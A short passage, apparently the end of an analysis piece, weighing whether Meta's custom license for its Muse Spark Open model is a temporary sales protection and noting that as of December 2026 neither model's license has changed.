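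Still, two releases are a small sample, and Meta is more open than it was in the spring, when it offered no new weights. A better test will come when Muse Spark Open is out of date and brings in little money. If Meta then moves it to Apache 2.0, the custom license will look like a temporary measure to protect sales.

As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have changed the license of either model. It can relax Muse Spark Open's terms at any time, as it relaxed Llama's in 2024 by dropping the ban on training other models.
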